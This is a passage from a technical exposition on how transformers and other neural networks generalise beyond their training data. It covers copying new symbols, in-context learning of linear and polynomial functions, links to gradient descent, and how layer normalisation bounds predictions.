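The assumption holds for a standard network if every letter in each place has its own input unit. The exchange then swaps two units, and with random starting weights neither has an advantage on average. If letters share units, the exchange is not a simple swap and the proof does not apply. Brugiapaglia and colleagues trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers 40 times for each encoding, keeping the rule and the networks the same. With separate units, the networks could not distinguish matching from non-matching new words. When each letter instead activated three of 26 units, they rated YY and ZZ higher than YZ and ZY, but were far from perfect.

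### Familiar symbols in new places

A transformer shares weights across positions, as a convolutional network does. It looks up the same vector for the digit 1 in every position and multiplies it by the same matrices. The proof about YY and YZ therefore does not apply directly, because Y has the same vector in both positions, and relabelling units cannot swap it with Z in the second position alone. But weight sharing does not force a transformer to copy. The positional encoding still marks the last position, so in Marcus's test the network could learn to write 0 there.

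Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Anchor Function*, ran a test fairly close to his. The input was a sequence of nine numbers, one of which was a 3, and the network had to output the number right after the 3. For the sequence 43, 33, 13, 3, 20, 89, 44, 24, 56, the answer is 20. In training, each number was left out of one of the possible answer positions, and the test used only these missing combinations of number and position. A four-layer transformer with 5.6 million parameters generalised well after 600 examples. An LSTM, an improved kind of recurrent network, needed about 2,200, and a fully connected network with 416 million parameters failed.

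*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports that a transformer can also work out a missing part of a rule. The study used cellular automata, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from the states of its neighbours, and left one pattern of neighbours out of the training data. Methods that interpolate between the known patterns never gave the right output for the missing one, because the rule involved exclusive-or, where changing any single input reverses the answer. A standard transformer gave the right output up to 100 per cent of the time. This does not contradict Marcus, because the missing pattern was a new combination of familiar cell values, and he had left open how well networks handle such combinations. It does count against the broader view that transformers can only interpolate between their training examples.

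### Symbols never seen in training

Zhang and colleagues used only numbers that appeared in training because they expected the network to fail on others. As in the "blicket" problem, training would not have shaped the vectors for those other numbers.

*When Can Transformers Reason with Abstract Symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) uses template tasks. A template is a string with placeholders, such as αα or αβ, and a label. Each example is made by replacing the placeholders with symbols, using different symbols for different placeholders. If αα has the label +1 and αβ has −1, the training data might contain AA, BB, AB and BA. The test uses symbols that were not in the training data, so CC should get +1 and CD should get −1. Another task uses short programs. The network learns that "a=1;b=-1;print(a)" has the label +1, and then has to label programs whose variable names are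 all new.

For tasks like these, where the answer is a number, they proved that fully connected networks fail however much data they get, which supports Marcus. They also proved that a transformer can succeed. Its error on a new string is, with high probability, at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

where n is the number of training examples, C is a constant for the task, and δ is part of the probability that the bound fails. The quantity ρ measures how varied the symbols are. It is one divided by the chance that an example of a given template contains a given symbol, taking the symbol and template for which this chance is highest. With two placeholders filled evenly from 1,000 symbols, each symbol appears in 2 examples out of 1,000, so ρ is 500. Both n and ρ have to grow for the error to vanish. A million examples built from the same ten symbols would not be enough to guarantee a small error.

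The proof is for an idealised one-layer transformer of unlimited width, in which only the final layer is trained. *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (2026) extends the guarantee to classification. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers and found the same trend, but the models needed very many examples to learn such simple rules.

Attention makes the difference because it compares positions with each other. In AA the two positions hold the same vector, and in AB they do not. The same is true of CC and CD, whatever the vectors for C and D happen to be. A standard attention head can use this fact, but it first multiplies the vectors by learned matrices that may obscure it. Boix-Adserà and colleagues therefore added one trainable number, a, to each head. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors at two positions, the score that determines the attention weight gains the term

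a(xᵢ · xⱼ)

This product is large when the two symbols are the same and close to zero when they differ, because random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles. On several template tasks, the change reduced the data needed by about a factor of ten.

### Copying a new symbol

Recognising that two new symbols match is easier for a transformer than outputting one of them. The simplest task that requires outputting a symbol is the identity function, which has the template α and the label α. The network learns to output A for A and B for B, and then has to output D for D, a symbol it has not seen before. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that for an attention-only transformer, early training does not reduce the error on unseen symbols when the vectors representing the symbols are very long. In their experiments, models did worse at the task as vector length increased from 64 to 4,096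 entries.

The reason is much the same as in the five-digit network. Training on A, B and C changes the weights only in the directions of their vectors. The vector for D is nearly at right angles to all three, so the network processes D almost as it did before training, just as training never adjusted w₅₅ in Marcus's network. A larger model has room for more vectors that are nearly at right angles to one another, so size makes the problem worse here.

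The remedy was to give each attention head a second trainable number, b. A head normally multiplies the vectors it attends to by learned matrices before passing them on. The change makes it also pass on b times the original vector, so a new symbol can reach the output intact. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that this lets training reduce the error on new symbols too. They also added both numbers to each head of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which increased its 117 million parameters by 288. When the model was trained on a small set of Wikipedia articles, the change lowered its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 64.0 to 60.5. On a larger set, perplexity fell only from 16.8 to 16.4.

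A model can also learn something like this preference from data. Several attention heads in the ordinary pretrained GPT-2 already had weights that resembled the added terms, and this model learned a template task from fewer examples than a GPT-2 that started from random weights. The inductive bias that Marcus found missing can come from earlier training as well as from a designer.

Transformers also fail to copy symbols that were absent from their training problems, according to the most detailed recent test. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) trained ten-layer transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?" The models had to copy symbols as they wrote out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before an answer. The training problems used between 150 and 9,600 different symbols, and the vocabulary included 100 more that appeared only in the test.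 Standard transformers solved problems with familiar symbols but failed if even one symbol was new. They had learned never to write it, and either left it out or replaced it with a familiar one.

Lazić and colleagues then added attention heads for copying, a version of the earlier remedy. Given enough different symbols in training, these models could handle one new symbol, but they failed when all the symbols in a problem were new. The cause was that the vectors for the unused symbols had become almost identical during training. If Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the vectors that the model uses to score two unused symbols as possible outputs, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between them by at most

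1 − λη + ηr²p

Here η is the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. The model's final vector has length at most r, and p is the highest probability that the model gives to an unused symbol. As the model learns that these symbols never come next, p approaches zero, the factor drops below one, and the vectors move closer together. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but the same collapse occurred in the experiments, which used a more elaborate method, AdamW.

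When Lazić and colleagues kept all the symbol vectors fixed at their random starting values, the models generalised to new symbols even without the copying heads. Adding the heads improved accuracy or reduced the variety of symbols needed. Resetting the vectors every 100 steps also worked if the symbols were varied enough or the models had the copying heads. The standard transformer therefore failed partly because of how it was trained. Fixing the vectors is not a practical solution for a general language model, which benefits from learning them.

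Language models rarely process a completely new token, because they split an unfamiliar word such as "blicket" into familiar pieces. Google's Gemma 3 models are an exception, as their vocabulary contains 99 tokens reserved for later use. Lazić and colleagues measured how closely the vectors for these tokens align, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The average was 0.78 in the smallest model (1 billion parameters), compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens, and 0.24 in the largest (27 billion), compared with 0.01. They then fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems. It reached about 90 per cent accuracy in under 500 steps when the symbols were adjectives or letters, but took about 5,000 steps when they were reserved tokens.

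## Fitting straight lines from examples in the prompt

Marcus tested whether networks could extend a single function beyond their training examples. Garg and colleagues instead gave their transformers a new function in every prompt, to find out whether a model can learn a new task from a prompt or only recognises tasks it met in training. With random functions, the experimenter knows exactly what the model has seen, whereas a language model's training text is too large and varied to settle the question. Later studies of in-context learning with numbers mostly follow this design.

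In their main experiment, each input x was a list of 20 numbers, and each function had the form

f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

with new coefficients w in every prompt. This is the 20-dimensional version of a straight line through the origin. There is no constant term, so with one input instead of 20 the class would include 2x but not 2x + 1. All inputs and coefficients came from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Each example gives one equation for the 20 unknown coefficients, so 20 examples determine the function.

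The training objective asks for a prediction at every point in the prompt. Let Pᵢ stand for the first i examples followed by the next input, and M(Pᵢ) for the model's prediction. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average, over random prompts, of

1/(k + 1) · Σᵢ (M(Pᵢ) − f(xᵢ₊₁))², with i running from 0 to k

Nothing in the objective refers to least squares or any other method of fitting.

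Garg and colleagues made training easier by starting with only five non-zero inputs and adding one every 2,000 steps. With 20 inputs, this gradual start only saved time. With 50, the model learned almost nothing in 500,000 steps without it, but with it came close to the best possible error.

Least squares reaches an error of 0 after 20 examples, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the best match among the 32 million functions used in training would have given an error of about 0.2 on a new function. Another model, trained on only 10,000 functions, did about as well, although its best match would have given an error of about 0.5.

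The same design also learned other kinds of function. A separate model was trained for each kind, and each picked up an inductive bias that suited its training distribution. When only three of the 20 coefficients were non-zero, the transformer's error after ten examples was 0.09, against 0.08 for Lasso, a version of least squares that favours zero coefficients. On small decision trees, the transformer's error after 100 examples was 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a standard tree-fitting program. These trees use only the signs of the inputs, and XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it received only the signs. On functions computed by small neural networks, the transformer's error after 100 examples was 0.17, the same as that of a small network of the same form trained on those examples.

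### Which changes the model tolerates

Garg and colleagues then tested the model trained on linear functions with prompts that differed from its training prompts. The model was still accurate when all the example inputs shared one pattern of plus and minus signs and the query had a different one, with an error of 0.004 after 40 examples. A method that looks for similar examples would have done much worse. When the query was at right angles to all the example inputs, the examples gave no information about it, and the model predicted a value close to zero, the best guess.

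The effects of changing the scale varied widely. The table gives the error after 40 examples when Garg and colleagues multiplied either the coefficients or all the inputs by a constant.

| Factor | Coefficients multiplied | Inputs multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

Least squares would have an error of 0 in every cell. The model was far more sensitive to the scale of the inputs than to the scale of the coefficients. Still, its error had begun to rise when the coefficients were three times their usual size, and later studies found that performance collapses when the coefficients grow further.

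### Gradient descent as attention

One explanation for these results is that the model runs a learning algorithm on the examples during its forward pass, the single sweep through the layers that turns a prompt into a prediction. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) and *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) developed this idea in parallel. The network's weights stay fixed, but the vectors passing through it hold a temporary model of the function, which later layers can improve.

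The simplest version uses one step of gradient descent. Take functions of the form f(x) = wx with a single input, and start from the guess w = 0. The squared error on the examples, ½Σᵢ(wxᵢ − yᵢ)², has the slope Σᵢ(wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, which at w = 0 equals −Σᵢyᵢxᵢ. A step against the slope with learning rate η gives w = ηΣᵢyᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a query x_q is

ŷ = η(Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ) · x_q

Linear attention leaves out the exponentials and division of ordinary attention and uses each score directly as a weight, so its output is Σᵢ(q·kᵢ)vᵢ. Suppose each position holds a complete example (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the learned matrices give x_q as the query, xᵢ as the key and ηyᵢ as the value. The output is then Σᵢ(x_q · xᵢ)(ηyᵢ), which is the same prediction.

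For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and η = 0.2, gradient descent computes Σᵢyᵢxᵢ = 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, which gives w = 0.2 × 10 = 2 and a prediction of 2 × 3 = 6. Linear attention computes scores of 3 and 6 for the two examples, with values of 0.4 and 0.8. Its output is 3 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.8 = 6. The examples lie on f(x) = 2x, so 6 is correct. Ordinary attention could not produce 6 from these values alone, because it can only average them.

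A single step found the right slope only because η suited the inputs. Least squares divides Σᵢyᵢxᵢ by Σᵢxᵢ², which is 1 + 4 = 5 here, and the step multiplies it by η = 0.2, which has the same effect. If the inputs double, the examples become (2, 4) and (4, 8). The function is still 2x, but Σᵢyᵢxᵢ is now 40, so the step gives a slope of 8, four times too steep. If the inputs stay at 1 and 2 but the function becomes 20x, the examples are (1, 20) and (2, 40), and the step gives the correct slope of 20. A learner that takes one step at a fixed rate can handle any coefficients but not a change in the scale of the inputs. The table above shows a similar asymmetry.

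However, the model of Garg and colleagues must do more than this. It did far better than one of the simple methods they compared it with, which estimates the coefficients by averaging the products yᵢxᵢ. This averaging amounts to one gradient step from zero.

A transformer with more layers can take more steps. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that improving the guess is equivalent to keeping it at zero and subtracting from each yᵢ what the new guess predicts for it. With η = 0.1, the first layer in the example reaches a slope of 1 and predicts 3, which leaves 1 of the first output and 2 of the second unexplained. The second layer takes the same kind of step using the remainders, (1, 1) and (2, 2), which adds 0.5 to the slope and raises the prediction to 4.5. A third layer raises it to 5.25, so each layer halves the remaining error.

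### What the trained models do

Von Oswald and colleagues trained single layers of linear attention on functions with ten inputs and compared them with the hand-built version. The predictions were almost identical, and after a simple rescaling the trained weights matched too. When the test inputs came from a wider range than in training, both versions' errors grew in the same way.

Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step to converge faster. In another test, inputs and outputs occupied separate positions, as in the prompts of Garg and colleagues. A two-layer model seemed to use its first layer to combine each input with its output, and it matched one gradient step rather than two. The match with gradient descent was weaker in models with ordinary attention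 and normalisation, which are closer to the transformers used in practice.

Akyürek and colleagues studied standard transformers, the best of which had 16 layers. On functions with eight inputs and no noise, this model's predictions nearly matched those of least squares, even with fewer than eight examples, when many functions fit equally well. For example, if a function of two inputs gives 2 for the input (1, 1), its coefficients could be (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1). Least squares usually picks (1, 1), the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares. The transformer had the same bias, which is sensible because the coefficients of its training functions were centred on zero.

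When the outputs were noisy, the transformer behaved like ridge regression, which chooses w to minimise

Σᵢ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ|w|²

The second term pulls the coefficients towards zero. The best value of λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the coefficients, and the transformer's predictions were closest to ridge regression with this value. A Bayesian learner who expects linear functions with normally distributed coefficients makes the same predictions, so ridge regression is close to the rule-based version of the model that Lucas and colleagues proposed for people.

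The apparent algorithm depended on the model's size. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. Akyürek and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to read quantities from the transformer's internal vectors. The probes could recover Σᵢyᵢxᵢ from about the seventh layer and the fitted coefficients from about the twelfth, which is the order both algorithms would require. This suggests that the model uses these quantities, but a probe can also find information that the model does not use.

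It is hard to identify an algorithm from predictions alone, because several methods reach the same answer. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers resemble second-order methods, which also use the curvature of the error and need far fewer steps than gradient descent. The models appear to fit the examples systematically, but it is less clear that they use gradient descent.

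### From possible weights to trained weights

The hand-built constructions show only what a transformer can represent. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe their theorems as bounds on the size needed to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) also treats representation and learning separately, and says it is unclear whether results from simplified settings carry over to standard transformers.

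Later constructions cover much more than straight lines. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, set the weights so that early layers compute the powers x, x², x³ and so on, and a final linear attention layer approximates the least-squares polynomial. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*, show that a single transformer can predict any function in a very broad class from noisy examples. The error can be made as small as desired with enough examples and a large enough network. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) gives weights that compute the least-squares answer directly, including the division that a single gradient step lacks.

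For a single layer of linear attention, mathematicians have closed the gap between construction and training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that the weights with the lowest training error are those that perform one gradient step. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, prove that training gets there, if it starts from suitable random weights and moves in infinitely small steps. They also work out what the trained layer computes. For a single input with mean 0 and variance s² in training, N examples in each training prompt and M in the test prompt, their formula becomes

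ŷ = x_q · (1/M)Σᵢyᵢxᵢ / (s²(1 + 2/N))

The layer divides by a constant it learned from its training data, whereas least squares would divide by the average of xᵢ² in the prompt. If all the test inputs are c times as large as in training, the prediction is therefore about c² times the correct answer. The polynomial construction of Hsu and colleagues has a similar weakness, because its last layer contains fixed numbers that suit one distribution of inputs.

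The single layer still failed when it was trained on inputs of many different scales. In one case that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett worked out, its average prediction was a third of the correct value. Full transformers did better. Those trained on a single scale handled moderate variation but failed when the variance was four or nine times as large. Training on varied scales improved the results, but the transformers were still less accurate than least squares at nine times the variance. The sensitivity to scale thus comes partly from the small architecture and partly from the training data.

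The full transformers also made much larger errors when the prompt contained more examples than any training prompt. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett suspect that the positional encodings for the extra positions caused these errors. Training never used those encodings, so they kept their random starting values. The weight for the last digit in Marcus's network stayed untrained for the same reason.

### How varied the training functions have to be

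Garg and colleagues noticed that 10,000 functions were enough for good performance. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) examined this more closely in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They drew a fixed set of linear functions with eight inputs and trained a transformer on prompts of 16 noisy examples from those functions only. They varied the size of the set from one model to the next, but always generated new inputs and noise.

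There are two natural ways to predict. A learner can assume that the function is one of those in the training set and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. This minimises the training error but fails on new functions. With a single input and training slopes of only 1 and 5, such a learner would see (1, 2) and (2, 4) and settle on a slope of almost exactly 1, although both points fit a slope of 2. The learner can instead use ridge regression, which allows any slope and does best on new functions.

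With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the first learner. With more, it began to do much better than that learner on new functions. A sharper change came between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ functions (about 16,000 and 33,000). Below this threshold, longer training on the same functions moved the model towards the first learner, and above it, towards ridge regression. Since the first learner still had a lower training error above the threshold, something in the training process evidently favoured the more general solution.

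The threshold only about doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, although the space of possible functions grows exponentially. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹², perhaps because it could not memorise as many functions. The shift in these tests was mild, because the new test functions came from the same normal distribution as the training functions and the inputs did not change.

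Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left a whole region of functions out of training. Their functions had ten inputs and coefficient vectors of length one, so each function corresponded to a direction in space. They trained 12 models, each only on functions within an angle φ of a fixed direction, with φ increasing from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. They then tested each model in narrow bands at all angles.

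Models trained with φ below about 120° did well on new functions inside the training region and worse outside it. Above about 120°, they did almost equally well everywhere, even on functions pointing nearly the opposite way from the centre of the region. With noisy outputs, the change came at about 135°. A Bayesian learner that took the training region as its prior could never do equally well everywhere, because its estimate would always stay inside the region.

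Narrow training also had an advantage, because models with φ up to about 90° beat least squares on functions from their own training region when there were few examples. Expecting lines to rise may help people in the same way when the line does rise.

In ten dimensions, about 94 per cent of all directions lie within 120° of any given one, so a model trained on that region had to extend its solution to only the remaining 6 per cent. But coverage alone does not explain the result, because the change came at about the same angle in three dimensions, where the training region covers 75 per cent of directions. The number of layers also made no difference.

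The number of training functions still mattered. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models with different angles and between 4 and 2,048 functions. Models trained on too few functions failed on new ones, even inside the training region. Models trained on many functions succeeded everywhere if the training region was wide, but only inside it if it was narrow. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which varied functions speed up training and let a model handle functions that had zero probability in training.

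These successes all involve new coefficients, with inputs drawn as in training. Goddard and colleagues note that transformers in other studies failed when the inputs came from a new distribution, or when the test coefficients were at right angles to all those in training. They suspect that the first failure came from too little variety in the training inputs. When they restricted the inputs instead of the coefficients to a region of directions, they again found a change from specialised to general behaviour, at about 105°, but the change was much less clear-cut.

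## Why the fit fails outside the training range

Garg and colleagues increased the coefficients of their test functions to at most three times their usual size, where the transformer's error had only begun to rise. Two later studies used larger coefficients and found that otherwise very accurate models then make enormous errors. Least squares stays accurate however steep the line is. The two later studies mainly used functions of a single input, so readers can plot a model's predictions and see where they diverge from the true function.

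### Boundary values

In the first study, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher trained more than 30 transformers on lines of the form f(x) = ax + b. The models had one to 18 layers, and some had only attention layers. In training, a, b and the inputs came from the same distribution, usually the standard normal. Each test used 100 new lines and prompts of up to 41 points. The researchers excluded the first two predictions in each prompt because fewer than two points cannot determine a line.

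When the test functions came from the training distribution, even many of the small models had errors close to zero. Networks with only feed-forward layers could not do the task, while a 12-layer model with only attention did as well as the full version. In the next test, a and b came from wider normal distributions, with a standard deviation σ of up to 10, and the inputs were unchanged. The 12-layer model's mean squared error was 0.3 at σ = 3, 2.9 at σ = 5 and 73.5 at σ = 10, where always answering zero would give 199.3. Larger models did better, but not by much. At σ = 10, the error was 64.6 with 18 layers and 153.2 with a single layer and a single head.

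A very crude method, averaging the outputs of the three examples nearest to the query, did far better on the same test. Its error was 4.0 at σ = 10, although it was less accurate than the transformers at σ = 1. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher included this method because other researchers had suggested that attention layers work in roughly this way, and the difference in results counts against that suggestion. The method's lower error at σ = 10 also shows that the prompts contained a lot of useful information that the transformers did not use.

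Plots of single functions showed that every model had boundary values, an upper and a lower limit that its predictions never passed. For example, one model was trained on f(x) = ax + b with a, b and x between −5 and 5, so its largest possible training output was 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. Given examples of f(x) = 9x, its predictions followed the line but levelled off at about 30 and −30. The line reaches 30 at an input of about 3.3, well inside the training range, so the model failed because the correct outputs were outside the range it was trained on. When the true values were much further outside that range, as with f(x) = 40x + 40, the predictions became erratic but stayed within the limits.

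Models trained on normal distributions also had boundary values, although a normal distribution has no largest value. For f(x) = 10x, they were about ±13.7 for a 12-layer model and ±12 for a 6-layer model.

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher conjecture that a model memorises the largest and smallest values in its training data and predicts by adapting stored sequences that resemble the prompt. They acknowledge that they have not shown this. They have a stronger case that the models do not carry out least squares, which has no boundary values. Least squares also gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but sorting the examples by increasing x lowered the 12-layer model's error at σ = 10 from 73.9 to 58.6.

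### Lines and polynomials with larger coefficients

The second study, by Naim, Bolte and Asher, covers polynomials of degree one to six and looks for the cause of the failure. It sets a fixed error tolerance for the two standards of success introduced earlier. In-distribution learning (ICL1) requires predictions within the tolerance only for functions, examples and queries from the training distributions. Distribution-independent learning (ICL2), the stricter standard, requires this accuracy for every function in the class, every query and every set of examples that determines the function. A polynomial of degree n has n + 1 coefficients, so n + 1 different points determine it, and polynomial least squares meets the stricter standard.

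Naim, Bolte and Asher trained a separate 12-layer transformer for each degree, with inputs and coefficients drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 and no noise. They then tested it with coefficients between −σ and σ, keeping the inputs between −1 and 1. The table gives the mean squared errors for the transformers and for another method that received the same examples.

| Method | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
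|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, lines | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Transformer, degree 6 | 0.0009 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 37.7 |
| Radial kernel, lines | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.057 | 0.230 |

Least squares is exact throughout. The radial-kernel method, like the radial-kernel model of human learning described earlier, relies on similarity between inputs. At σ = 1 it is much less accurate than the transformer, but at σ = 10 its error is less than a hundredth of the transformer's.

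Some increase in error is natural, because a method with the same relative accuracy makes squared errors 100 times as large when the outputs are ten times as large. The radial kernel's error rises by about that much, but the transformer's error on lines rises by a factor of three million. Divided by the average squared output to remove the effect of size, the transformer's error still rises from 0.00002 at σ = 1 to 0.02 at σ = 2, 0.15 at σ = 3 and 0.65 at σ = 10. On this scale, always answering zero gives an error of 1.

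The queries in this test come from the same range as the example inputs, so the task is mostly interpolation. Almost every query has examples close by on both sides, so a similarity-based method does well. The transformer therefore fails at an easier task than the extrapolation that psychologists asked people to do. The function itself, however, lies outside the transformer's training distribution.

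The errors are also similar for all six degrees. A polynomial of degree six is harder to fit than a line, so a model that carried out some form of regression should make larger errors at degree six. The similarity suggests that the models have trouble with the size of the numbers rather than with fitting the function.

The fit can also fail when inputs are no larger than those in training. Naim, Bolte and Asher trained another model on lines with inputs between 0 and 1, then tested it on inputs between −1 and 0. Its accuracy fell sharply as soon as the inputs became negative. In a further experiment, they drew the training coefficients from two separate intervals, −1 to 0 and 1 to 2. The model predicted f(x) = 1.5x + 1.5 accurately for inputs within the training range but failed abruptly for inputs outside it.

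The researchers also tried functions with ten inputs, each computed by a random neural network with 100 hidden units. Relative error rose from 0.23 to 0.79 when they multiplied the outputs by ten, and to 0.77 when they tripled the width of the input range. This is weaker evidence than the polynomial results, because the model was not very accurate even within the training range.

### Training on a wider range

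One possible remedy is to train on larger numbers. Naim, Bolte and Asher trained otherwise identical models on lines with inputs and coefficients from wider ranges. They tested every model on inputs between −1 and 1, as before.

| Training range | σ = 1 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| −100 to 100 | 2,218 | 2,472 | 2,093 |

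Training on a moderately wider range makes the model much more accurate with large coefficients but less accurate with small ones. The first study found the same trade-off. A six-layer model trained on numbers between −5 and 5 had an error of 15.07 at σ = 10, compared with 50.35 for one trained on the standard normal distribution, but its error at σ = 1 was 0.02 instead of practically zero. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher call this a dilemma because a model can't be both general and precise.

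The last model in the table does badly on small numbers largely because it was trained on much larger ones. The test outputs are never larger than 20, so always answering zero would give a much smaller error than the model's 2,218. But training minimised the squared error on outputs as large as 10,100. The average squared output in training was about 11 million, and 2,218 is only about 0.02 per cent of that. By the same measure, the models trained on −5 to 5 and −10 to 10 have errors of roughly 0.01 per cent, so all three models are about equally precise relative to the numbers they learned from. Naim, Bolte and Asher do not treat the last model's failure as a sign of an architectural limit either.

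The fit depends on how many training examples fall in a region as well as on how wide the training range is. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* reports that a trained linear-attention model follows the least-squares line less closely near the edges of the input range, where it had few training examples.

### The bound from the final normalisation

Naim, Bolte and Asher explain the boundary values by the normalisation just before the readout. Let z be the vector that arrives there, with d entries, mean m and standard deviation s. Normalisation first turns it into

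u = (z − m) / √(s² + δ)

where δ is a tiny positive number that prevents division by zero. By the definition of the standard deviation, the squared entries of z − m add up to ds². The squared entries of u therefore add up to ds²/(s² + δ), which is always less than d, so the length of u is less than √d.

Next, the network multiplies each entry of u by a learned factor γᵢ and adds a learned number βᵢ. The result has a length of at most γ√d + |β|, where γ is the largest absolute value among the factors and |β| is the length of the vector of added numbers. This limit depends only on the network's weights, not on the prompt.

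The readout is usually a weighted sum of the entries, plus a constant c. If w is the vector of readout weights, it follows that

|prediction| ≤ |w|(γ√d + |β|) + |c|

In a model with 256 entries, √d is 16, so with γ = 1, β = 0, c = 0 and readout weights of length 2, no prediction can be larger than 32. Given two points from f(x) = 2x + 1 and the query 1,000, such a model cannot output the correct answer, 2,001. More complicated continuous readouts also have bounded predictions, because any continuous function is bounded on a closed and bounded set. Every nonconstant polynomial is unbounded, so no transformer with this kind of readout can meet the stricter standard for polynomials on all inputs.

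Normalisation inside the layers doesn't limit the size of the output on its own, because each step adds its result to its input vector, so a large number can still reach the end of the network. Only normalising the vector that the readout uses directly sets a firm limit.

The theorem does not specify how high the limit is, and with other weights the same network could have a limit of a million. In the test at σ = 10, the true outputs are at most 20 in size, and the proof does not rule out a transformer producing them. Training on small outputs does not favor weights that give a higher limit, which would explain why the limits in the first study were often close to the largest outputs in training.

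Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, see the same kind of limit as an advantage. Their example is a robot arm whose controller might apply a dangerous voltage when a camera image is brighter than any in training. For fully connected networks of unlimited width, they proved that a single normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the average trained network's output bounded on all inputs, while without one, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. They also proved that, even with the normalisation, some weights fit the training data perfectly but give arbitrarily large outputs, so the guarantee depends on how the network is trained.

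Their experiments with ordinary networks fit this account. Each network learned a sine wave, a line or a quadratic. Without normalisation, the networks continued in the direction the curve had at the edge of the training data, much as people tend to do. With normalisation, the predictions soon levelled off, which is safer for a robot arm but gives the wrong values when the function is a straight line.

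### The failure remains without the bound

The transformer fails in the same way without the final normalisation, so the problem is not just that this step prevents it from outputting a right answer it has computed internally. Naim, Bolte and Asher first removed the final normalisation from an already trained model, and the error jumped to 434 even at σ = 1. This result is weak evidence, because the readout had learned to work with normalised vectors. They therefore trained a new model without the final normalisation, which left its predictions with no fixed limit. Its error was 0.0000044 at σ = 1, lower than the original model's, but 0.63 at σ = 3 and 35.98 at σ = 10.

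*Analyzing limits for in-context learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher), an earlier workshop version of this work, reported that removing normalisation unexpectedly improved the results but did not solve the problem. That version concentrated on attention-only models. In the newer comparison, removing normalisation improves the results slightly at σ = 2, from 0.04 to 0.025, but not at large σ.

Another test checks directly whether a model responds to the scale of the outputs. If every output in the prompt is multiplied by α, the function and the correct answer are multiplied by α too. Least squares and the single step of gradient descent described in the previous section both multiply their predictions by exactly α. Naim, Bolte and Asher took prompts from the training distribution, multiplied the outputs by various factors and measured how much the average size of the model's predictions grew.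 With and without the final normalisation, the predictions grew more slowly than the outputs, and the gap widened as α increased.

This is strong evidence against the idea that these models run plain gradient descent or least squares on whatever examples they receive. They may still do something close to it within the training range. For instance, both methods use the products yᵢxᵢ, which a network can approximate very well for small numbers but badly for large ones.

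The result also suggests a simple repair, which is to divide the outputs in each prompt by their typical size and then multiply the prediction by the same number. When Naim, Bolte and Asher tried this, the error fell for very large coefficients but rose from 0.000009 to 0.10 at σ = 1. So the scale of the outputs explains only part of the failure.

### How attention can lose most of the examples

The second mechanism that Naim, Bolte and Asher propose concerns how attention divides its weights. Suppose that a head chooses among n positions and the highest score exceeds all the others by at least Δ. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for the highest weight by the exponential of the highest score gives

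a_top = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(zⱼ − z_top))

where the sum covers the other n − 1 positions. Each term in the sum is at most e^(−Δ), so

a_top ≥ 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ))

With n = 40 and Δ = 5, the sum is at most 39 × 0.0067, or 0.26, so the top position receives a weight of at least 0.79. With Δ = 10, it receives more than 0.99.

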